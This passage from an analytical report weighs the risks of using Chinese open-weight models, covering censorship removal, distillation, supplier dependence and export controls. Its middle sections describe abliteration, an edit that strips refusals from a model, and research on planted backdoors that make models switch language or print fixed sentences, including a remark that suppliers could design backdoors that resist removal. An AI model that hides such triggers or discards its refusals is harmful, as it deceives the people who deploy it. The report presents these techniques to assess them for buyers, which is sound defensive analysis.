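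| Steering | 61.8% | 24.8% | 2.2% | 23.0% | 46.4% | 9.7% |
| Refusal removal | 61.2% | 23.4% | 0.8% | 24.5% | 57.8% | 0.6% |
| *GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison* | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

No technique was best for both models on every measure. Worked examples drew the most facts from the 32B model but did not reduce the 8B model's falsehoods. Honesty fine-tuning helped the 8B model far more. For 73% of the facts, up from 26%, the fine-tuned model got the fact right more often than it contradicted it across ten answers to each question. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have had this information.

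The falsehood rate can mislead on its own. In another test, the researchers had the models write the user's side of the conversation. The 8B model's falsehood rate fell to 14.9%, but the model wrote so little that it stated only 8.6% of the facts.

Even with the transcript, about one in six of the 32B model's answers contained falsehoods. A few of these probably reflect ordinary mistakes or marking errors, since GPT-4.1 mini contradicted at least one fact in 3.9% of its own answers. The rest could have two causes. Censorship training may have taught the models particular answers to particular questions, which techniques that encourage honesty or discourage refusals in general may not undo. The models may also have learned some falsehoods as fact from censored sources, in which case they couldn't reveal the truth because they never learned it. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause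 contributed.

Some techniques seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than making the model more honest. Answers improved even when the examples before the question were random chats unrelated to truthfulness. Fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions and answers also helped. This suggests the censorship is fairly shallow, at least in these models.

The best prompting techniques also worked on much larger models. With the transcript, the share of answers containing a falsehood fell from 37.6% to 5.6% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 and from 43.8% to 13.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Because of these models' size, the researchers didn't try fine-tuning or steering them.

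The researchers chose the questions because Qwen often answered them falsely, so all these rates are much higher than a typical user would encounter. The selection also favoured false answers over refusals. Casademunt and colleagues expect refusal removal to do much better on questions that the models always refuse.

### Using a censored model to detect its own falsehoods

Casademunt and colleagues also showed each model its own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its false answers and 8% of its truthful ones. This was close to GPT-4.1 mini, which flagged 90% of the same false answers and 6% of the truthful ones. The 8B model flagged 96% of its false answers but also 29% of its truthful ones.

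The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked the 8B model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased, it answered yes for 21% of its false responses and 52% of its truthful ones, which is worse than guessing.

Suppose a newsroom collects 1,000 answers from Qwen3-32B, of which 100 are false. At the measured rates, the model would flag 81 of the false answers and about 75 of the 900 truthful ones. If people checked the 156 flagged answers, 19 false ones would remain among the other 844, and the error rate would fall from 10% to about 2%.

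The newsroom would probably do somewhat worse, because the researchers left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful. And because the check tests for false statements, it could pass an accurate answer that omits the most important fact.

A detector called a probe, which needs less compute, reads the model's internal activations. The researchers trained it on pairs of identical statements, one given with an instruction to provide accurate information and the other with an instruction to provide inaccurate information. On the 8B model it flagged 69% of false answers and only 3% of truthful ones, but on the 32B model it flagged 43% of truthful ones.

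Using Qwen to check itself can work, though it seems to go against the earlier advice to choose a checker with independent errors. Qwen often has the right information and gives the wrong answer anyway. The check can't catch mistakes a model makes because it lacks a fact. A buyer also shouldn't rely on it against deliberate deception, since a supplier could train a model to approve its own false answers.

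### Why slant can survive when refusals don't

Refusal removal is popular because it is cheap and needs no new answers. Hobbyists call it abliteration and often publish the results as "uncensored" models. They run a model on harmful and harmless requests, average its activations on each set, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction, *r*, which they scale to length 1. They then change each matrix of weights *W* that adds to the model's main stream of activations:

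*W*′ = *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*).

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that points along *r*. After the edit, the matrix can no longer push the model towards refusing in that way. But the edit adds no information, and the harmful requests used to find *r* might be about making weapons rather than Taiwan. An official account of Taiwan's history isn't a refusal, so there is no particular reason to expect the edit to remove it.

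Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and an abliterated copy. Ko asked each model whether opposing statements about Taiwan were true, in English and in Traditional and Simplified Chinese. A model's score is its average probability of agreeing with Taiwan's side minus that of agreeing with Beijing's, so it runs from −1 to +1.

Abliteration removed every refusal on the 1989 protests and raised the model's scores for agreement with Taiwan's constitutional position by 0.21 to 0.34. Yet the edited model still affirmed in all three scripts that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, and it still used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989. A four-sentence system prompt raised the edited model's scores much further, to between 0.93 and 0.97. This shows that the model is easy to redirect, but not that it became neutral, because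 the scores measure agreement with one side.

Casademunt and colleagues found the same problem. Refusal removal cut the 8B model's refusals from 17.6% to 0.6%, but responses containing a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. If both figures are shares of all responses, the falsehood rate among questions the model answered barely changed, from about 55% to 58%, so the edit mostly turned refusals into answers as unreliable as the rest. Falsehoods fell in the 32B model, though the repair training may account for some of that.

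Yang and colleagues found state-aligned framing in 10.9% of answers and open refusals in 4.1%. Even if retraining removed every refusal from models like those, the larger problem of framing would remain, and users would lose the warning sign they can see.

### What distillation passes on

A buyer can also distil a Chinese model into a different one, hoping to copy its skills without its censorship. It is not clear whether this works. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship transferred strongly only when they added censored answers to the training data themselves, not in the models that DeepSeek had released. Ko's *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites their work but makes the broader claim that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it.

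Training on only ten of R1's stock answers, rather than the 30 described earlier, made the model censor 82% of new questions about Taiwan. Training on ten identical refusals instead raised this to 98.5%, probably because one fixed sentence is easier to learn. Anyone distilling a Chinese model should therefore search the training data for political answers, since even a handful can have a large effect.

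Tests for censorship in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 have produced conflicting results. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in 0.15% of its answers. Casademunt and colleagues found that it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1, possibly because the original Llama was uncensored, so they left it out of their study. But Rager and colleagues found that it refused to discuss many topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that the original Llama would discuss.

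The way each team started the model's reasoning may explain the difference. Rager and colleagues found that the model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of its refusals, and Naseh and colleagues had shown that R1 usually answers once it starts to reason. A small difference in formatting could therefore reveal or hide the censorship. Rager and colleagues were also searching for refusals, and they counted a topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half of a few requests about it.

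Other companies' distillations can also be slanted. China Media Project tested Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which the Californian company Bespoke Labs had trained using R1. Asked about Taiwan, the model recommended an open mind and respect for differing views, then added that Taiwan is an integral part of Chinese territory.

Slant is harder to trace to distillation when a model has many sources. Ko's second study tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, whose published training sources include data generated by Chinese models. The model gave a 91% probability that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when the statement was in Simplified Chinese, but only 6% when it was in Traditional Chinese. The Chinese models' data could have contributed to this gap, but so could ordinary web pages. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese-language web documents and found that Simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms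 3.7 times as often as Traditional text did.

A model can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

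This makes distilling R1 into Llama look safer than training a model on outputs from its own relatives. It could also matter for MAI-DS-R1, because Microsoft retrained R1 partly on R1's own answers. A filter that removed every political sentence wouldn't necessarily remove a trait passed on this way. But nobody has shown that political censorship spreads through subliminal learning, and one finding by Casademunt and colleagues points the other way. Their fine-tuning generally worked better with training answers written by the censored models themselves than with answers written by Western models.

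The paper also reports that training Qwen on ordinary chat data made it more truthful when the data kept its original answers, but less truthful when DeepSeek had written the answers. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because Qwen and DeepSeek have different base models. Something may have carried over more directly through DeepSeek's style. A buyer therefore can't assume that training data is harmless just because the questions in it are harmless.

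### Retraining against a backdoor nobody has found

All of these efforts targeted a known fault. A buyer who fears a hidden backdoor doesn't know what to train against, and *Sleeper Agents* showed that general safety training can leave one in place. Most methods for removing backdoors need the trigger, a clean model for comparison, or a lot of computing power.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to ignore one known trigger would also make it ignore others. The experiments used six models with one to eight billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a different sequence of three rare words. Two made the model switch to French or German, two made its text positive or negative, two changed its capitalisation, and two made it write "MY NAME IS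 BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. In 1% of the texts, they inserted the trigger and left the ordinary continuation unchanged, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. Then they tested all the backdoors on 1,000 new texts.

In the eight-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not suppress it, so forgetting alone doesn't explain this. But removing any of the other kinds of backdoor left the two fixed-sentence backdoors almost intact.

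The Gaperon models came closest to a buyer's situation, because their developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pre-training. Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the backdoor that forced lower-case text also weakened the French and German ones. A buyer might likewise plant a harmless backdoor in a downloaded model and then remove it, hoping to remove the supplier's backdoor too.

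The researchers think this works when two removals change the model in similar ways. For each component *c*, they measured how much a removal changed its activations on texts containing the target trigger. If *s*ᵢ(*c*) is the average change from removing backdoor *i*, the distance between two removals is

*D*(*i*, *j*) = Σ |*s*ᵢ(*c*) − *s*ⱼ(*c*)|, summed over all components.

The target backdoor worked less often when a removal's changes were closer to those that removing the target itself would make. In the larger Llama, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and how often the backdoor still worked was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. The backdoor usually worked normally until the distance fell below a threshold, then suddenly worked much less often. A defender needs the target's trigger to calculate this distance, so they can't use it to check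 whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

The triggers also shared the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd three-word phrase. That wouldn't help if the trigger were an agency's name or a date. The fixed sentences survived, which is worrying because a backdoor that always runs the same command may be more like them than like a change of language. None of the backdoors was a secret loyalty, and all the models were far smaller than Kimi K2. A supplier that read the paper could also design a backdoor that takes unusual changes to remove.

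### Knowing whether it worked

When the censorship is known, a buyer can compare results before and after retraining, as Microsoft did. Others can then test accuracy, framing or a quantised copy to find what the first measurement missed, as they did with R1 1776.

A model with an unknown backdoor passes the buyer's tests before and after retraining. The buyer would see the same result whether the retraining removed the backdoor, failed to remove it, or had no backdoor to remove.

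A buyer can plant test backdoors in the model and measure what share of them retraining removes. If retraining removed half of all backdoors like the supplier's, an estimated 5% chance that the model has a working one would fall to about 2.5%. But the test gives only indirect evidence of that share, because any backdoor the supplier planted may differ from the buyer's.

Retraining a small model this way is cheap enough to be worth trying, provided the buyer checks afterwards that the model still does its job. But it doesn't justify giving the model more access to networks or secrets. The buyer should also keep the original weights. If someone later discovers a trigger, the buyer could then test it on both copies to learn whether the retraining had worked.

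## Dependence on the supplier's upgrades, licences and tools

A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it as long as it has computers that can run it, and Alibaba can't switch the copy off. But the company will probably want a better model next year, and it already relies on other people's software and chips to run this one. Alibaba's power over the company depends on which of these it controls: the newer models, the software or the chips.

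### What a user still needs after downloading

| What the user needs | Who controls it | Could others take over? | What switching involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The downloaded copy | The user | No need | Nothing |
| Newer versions | The supplier | Only by training a competing model | Retesting, new prompts, repeated fine-tuning |
| Licence terms for newer versions | The supplier | No | Paying, or staying on an older version |
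| Training and serving software | Open-source projects in several countries | Yes, because anyone may copy the code | Some engineering work |
| Hosting sites | Hugging Face (American), ModelScope (Chinese) | Yes, by keeping another copy of the files | Storage and bandwidth |
| Chip software | The chip's maker | With difficulty | Adapting software, or buying other chips |
| Synthetic training data | Whoever owns the model that writes it | Yes, with a comparable model | Generating the data and training again |

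CEPA's *Why China's Open Source Message Wins* warns that a country can download a model freely and still come to depend on Chinese chips, cloud services, development tools and updates. That can happen, but the tools are less likely to be Chinese than the models.

Serving software loads the weights and answers users' requests. One of the most popular programs, vLLM, began at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the US-based Linux Foundation. SGLang, its main open competitor, grew out of LMSYS, a research group with roots at Berkeley and other American universities. Chinese institutions have a larger role in training software. ByteDance started verl, for reinforcement learning, and researchers at Beihang University in Beijing started LLaMA-Factory, for fine-tuning.

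All four have licences that let anyone copy and change the code. If ByteDance abandoned verl, its users could continue from the last public version, but someone would have to maintain it. A supplier still has some influence over serving software, because a model with an unusual design may not run on vLLM until someone adapts vLLM to it, and the supplier's engineers know the design best.

Chinese researchers worry about depending on foreign tools. In *Suggestions on building China’s artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that most Chinese AI frameworks build on foreign ones such as PyTorch. Chinese developers also rely heavily on GitHub and Hugging Face, although people in China can't reach Hugging Face directly. Long, Liu and colleagues also note that GitHub once restricted developers in Iran and Syria.

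China has its own hosting site, ModelScope. Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started it in November 2022, according to ModelScope's *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026), which describes the site as neutral and non-profit. Alibaba's role gives a wary buyer reason to doubt that neutrality, but a hosting site is easy to replace because anyone who has saved the files can share them elsewhere if the licence allows it.

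Chip software is harder to replace. Huawei's CANN does for its Ascend chips roughly what CUDA does for Nvidia's. Huawei said in 2025 that it would open-source CANN, but the code is written for Ascend chips, so customers would still depend on Huawei for the chips. Companies that run Qwen on Nvidia chips don't have this dependence, but it could matter for a country that buys a whole Chinese data centre because the model that comes with it is free.

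Lawfare sees this dependence as the purpose of open weights, which it calls "useless without the intricate, interconnected stack" of more expensive components. A model does need a stack, but not necessarily a Chinese one. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on servers in the United States.

### Newer versions and their terms

Only the supplier can release the next Qwen or Kimi, and it can decide to withhold the weights. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that this turn towards closed releases worried developers because so many of them built on Qwen.

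Alibaba released the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of revenue from outside companies that host the model. The House Homeland Security Committee says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

These terms weaken the argument that open weights let many companies compete to offer the same model. A hospital with its own servers may still pay nothing, but a business that can't afford servers has to rent the model from a host, which may pass on the supplier's share. A supplier that negotiates with each large customer could also refuse some of them. Because the files are still public, that refusal is only a legal barrier, which a government might ignore in a crisis but a listed company probably couldn't.

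Older versions usually keep their original terms. Alibaba released the open Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence and can't revoke it from users who comply with its conditions. A buyer should therefore save a copy of the licence with the weights.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, has given a reason to expect Chinese laboratories to release fewer free models if they catch up. In a March 2024 interview quoted in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), he said that open-sourcing a leading model "would very likely be irrational" for the company that had it, and that companies that were behind might open-source theirs instead. Moonshot had not yet released open weights for any of its Kimi models. By August 2025, after Moonshot had released Kimi K2, Yang described openness as partly a belief and partly a business tactic. One benefit was finding customers,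 such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of K2.

If Yang's first answer still describes the incentives, the supply of free upgrades is least secure when China is ahead, which is also when other countries would most need a check on China.

Upgrades to Chinese models may depend on American companies. In July 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. The chairmen want to penalise illicit distillation and scrutinise the data sales. If distillation and data sales matter as much as the chairmen believe, these measures would also slow the upgrades that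 American users of Chinese models are waiting for.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House investigation gives the most detailed public account of how companies use Chinese open models. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican committee chairmen who led it, want to restrict those models. They formed their view before they collected the evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes their opening letter to Airbnb, in which they already wrote that American adopters were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the results in November.

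The facts about the companies come largely from the companies themselves, and a company under investigation for using Chinese AI has good reason to say that it could easily stop.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

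DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

The difference probably comes from what the company built around each model. Switching the model behind a simple chatbot may take little more than new prompts and tests. In a larger system, other programs may rely on the model's output format, and engineers may have tuned the system around the model's mistakes. The engineers would have to find and change all of that before switching. This work has little to do with the model's country of origin, and a company would face it when leaving an American model too.

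Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. This limits the developer's leverage, since it can't raise their prices or withdraw a service. It also means that spending records don't show the dependence.

### Models under new names

The third company, Anysphere, makes the Cursor coding platform. It built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot and released it in 2026 as its own flagship model. IANS reports that Moonshot's role became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

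Hiding a model's origin takes little effort. A company can download the weights, train them further, rename the model and sell access through its own service. Customers see only the model's answers, so they can't compare its weights with Kimi's. A customer could also buy another company's product that uses Composer 2, and that company may not know the model's origin either.

Asking a model who made it isn't reliable. Kotasthane and colleagues cite evidence that Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, perhaps because it trained on Claude's outputs. They also cite a study that found Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used tools more similarly than some pairs of Claude models did, so an auditor who relied on behaviour alone might mistake a Chinese model for an American one.

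A team that had Composer 2 write code and Kimi review it might think the two models had different origins, although both came from Moonshot.

### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. Lawfare adds that China's AI expansion involves many of the same companies and countries as its telecoms expansion.

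The comparison fits how companies adopt these models, because each makes a sensible decision about its own costs and nobody adds up the risk to the country. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to keep putting low prices ahead of security.

The telecoms comparison works less well after a break with the supplier. Telecoms operators need spare parts and software fixes from the manufacturer, so a dispute can leave them with equipment they can't maintain. A downloaded model has no parts to wear out. Replacing it doesn't require sending technicians to thousands of radio towers, and DoorDash could apparently move most of its uses to another model very quickly. The $5 billion bill is therefore a poor guide to what removing Chinese models would cost.

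The chairmen are right that models are harder to find. An inspector can see a Huawei radio on a tower, but Composer 2's customers had no sign of its origin. If a government had to remove a model because someone had found a backdoor in it, finding the model's derivatives might cost more than replacing them.

Kotasthane and colleagues prefer to compare Chinese AI with Chinese solar panels, which keep producing electricity whatever their manufacturer does. They argue that AI models create more dependence because they need continuing updates and support. How much they need these depends on the task. A frozen copy of Qwen could summarise Airbnb's support calls for a long time, because the calls won't become much harder to summarise next year. But a security team faces attackers who will have better models next year, so its frozen copy would gradually stop being good enough.

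China's military seems comfortable with offline copies. IANS reports that one of its projects was to use models from four Chinese companies on an isolated network. The chairmen stress that American companies use some of the same model families. That overlap is weak evidence of risk, because armies and businesses also share operating systems, but the project does suggest that local copies are useful for demanding work.

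### State strategy and commercial motives

Chinese government policy is part of the evidence that China wants other countries to depend on its models. The House chairmen quote a State Council direction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes the State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which made widespread adoption the main aim of Chinese AI policy. The initiative set goals for international cooperation as well as for industry and public services. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI.

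The most striking phrase in the House report has weaker support. The chairmen write in their foreword that researchers at a state academy described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Such researchers don't speak for the government, and because the foreword names neither them nor the publication, readers can't tell whether they were recommending this approach, predicting it or criticising it.

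Some Chinese researchers have made related arguments under their own names. Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, summarises DeepSeek's method in three steps: making up for weaker hardware with better software, spreading through open source, and putting the ecosystem first. In *China's AI Gambit*, Liu, who runs a robotics company and a research centre in Shenzhen, urges China to export products with its open-source standards built in, so that buyers adopt the standards with the products. Liu's model is the American government's promotion of the internet protocol TCP/IP in the 1980s. Liu says that China still trails the United States in open-source communities and standards bodies.

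The laboratories mostly describe their motives in commercial terms. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says that open models create demand for computing, which Alibaba's cloud division sells. The division's revenue grew 34% from a year earlier in the quarter ending in September 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that closed models give only a temporary advantage and that open source earns a company respect. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says that Chinese companies share their models because they can't win with closed ones.

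Chinese companies probably took up open-source AI for commercial reasons before the state made it part of its strategy. Interconnect's *Chinese Open Source*, by a former GitHub employee, says that Chinese leaders did not treat open source as strategic until DeepSeek's success. *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that China made open-source AI a larger part of its national strategy after the United States tightened its chip controls.

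A company might stop releasing open models if it could earn more by selling access, and a state might stop the releases if it gained more from withholding models than from spreading them. A user who relies on upgrades therefore needs both the company and the state to keep favouring openness.

### If Beijing limits downloads

Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese model weights. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a July 2026 Financial Times report that China's commerce ministry and other regulators had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the weights freely.

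On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts API access. China says the changes are routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

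Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also said that companies could continue their business "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). So the proposal hasn't cut off access to Chinese models, but registration would give the government a chance to stop a release.

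The exemption for APIs is of little use to someone who wants a check on China, because a user gains independence by having the model itself, and the controls would apply to transferring it.

Restrictions could also be partial. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that China might release weights six months after the API version, require licences for the largest models, or favour countries in a Chinese-led AI organisation. A laboratory could publish weights that reason well but withhold the training that lets the model use tools. Kotasthane and colleagues expected such limits to begin around late 2028. Webster thinks officials will act only if the security risks outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of openness.

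If the supplier stopped releasing upgrades, checks that already run on a downloaded copy would still work, but the copy would fall further behind. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed model in early December 2026. If upgrades had stopped then, the copy would be about 458 days behind a year later.

China's leverage would depend on how soon others filled the gap. Kotasthane and colleagues think that China would gain real bargaining power if this took 12 to 18 months, but would mainly lose customers if it took only a few. The best American open model was 177 days behind the frontier. If American open models stayed that far behind, one would match the frozen Kimi after about 84 days (177 − 93). That suggests China would have little leverage today over a country that could use American models, but the estimate assumes that American companies keep releasing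 open models.

### Comparing the remedies

The House report makes 12 recommendations, and a buyer can also take precautions without waiting for a government.

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic open models | Roughly $200 million to train one frontier model, plus research | Creates an alternative source of upgrades | Needs repeating for each generation |
| Records of model origin | Paperwork and checks | Shows which products would need changing | Depends on honest disclosure |
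| Procurement bans | Higher prices or weaker models for the affected users | Reduces exposure in sensitive work | Creates no alternative |
| A second supplier kept ready | Regular testing and some duplicate work | Makes a switch faster | Fails if both suppliers face the same restriction |

Domestic open models are the most expensive remedy and the only one that could replace the supplier's upgrades. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that one training run costs $200 million in 2026. The $5 billion that Congress provided to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment would pay for 25 such runs, though experiments and staff would add a good deal to the cost. The chairmen found that the United States lacked an open model that could compete on price and performance. Less than two weeks after their report, Amazon released Ergo, which narrowed the gap in performance. But Amazon could keep its next model closed,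 as Alibaba did with its best Qwen 3.6 model. A government that wants a reliable supply might have to pay for open releases or require them in its contracts.

Recording where models come from takes far fewer resources. Smalley reports that the chairmen want a standard for doing this and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list. It would be more useful if it also covered the models that generated the training data, because an American model can inherit traits from Chinese models' outputs without containing any Chinese weights.

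Procurement bans protect particular users. The chairmen would bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models without a waiver, and would keep the models out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. This makes sense where a hidden fault could do great damage, because an audit can't rule one out. But without good records, a contractor could break the rule unknowingly by using a product like Composer 2. A ban also doesn't increase the supply of alternatives, except perhaps by guaranteeing customers for domestic developers.

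Keeping a second supplier ready suits companies and smaller countries that can't train a frontier model. They regularly run their own tests on another supplier's model and keep their prompts and fine-tuning data in a form that works with both models. Suppose staying on an outdated model costs a company $100,000 a month, and preparation cuts the time to switch from six months to one. Preparation then saves $500,000 if the company has to switch. If the chance of that is 10% a year, preparation is worth up to $50,000 a year.

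A second supplier helps only against risks it doesn't share with the first. DoorDash's 25 Chinese model families protect it if one developer fails or raises its prices, but a Chinese export rule could stop upgrades to all 25 at once.

India faces this choice with both superpowers. Kotasthane and two colleagues at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, cite a July 2026 report that Indian companies were increasingly switching to Chinese models to save money. One investor said start-ups had cut their costs by "an order of magnitude". The researchers want India to keep access to both American and Chinese models and to build its own strengths in applications, industrial data and specialised fine-tuning, rather than impose a ban or try to match the frontier laboratories. An Indian company that followed this advice could switch if either government cut off new releases, but it would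 have no domestic frontier model to use if both did.
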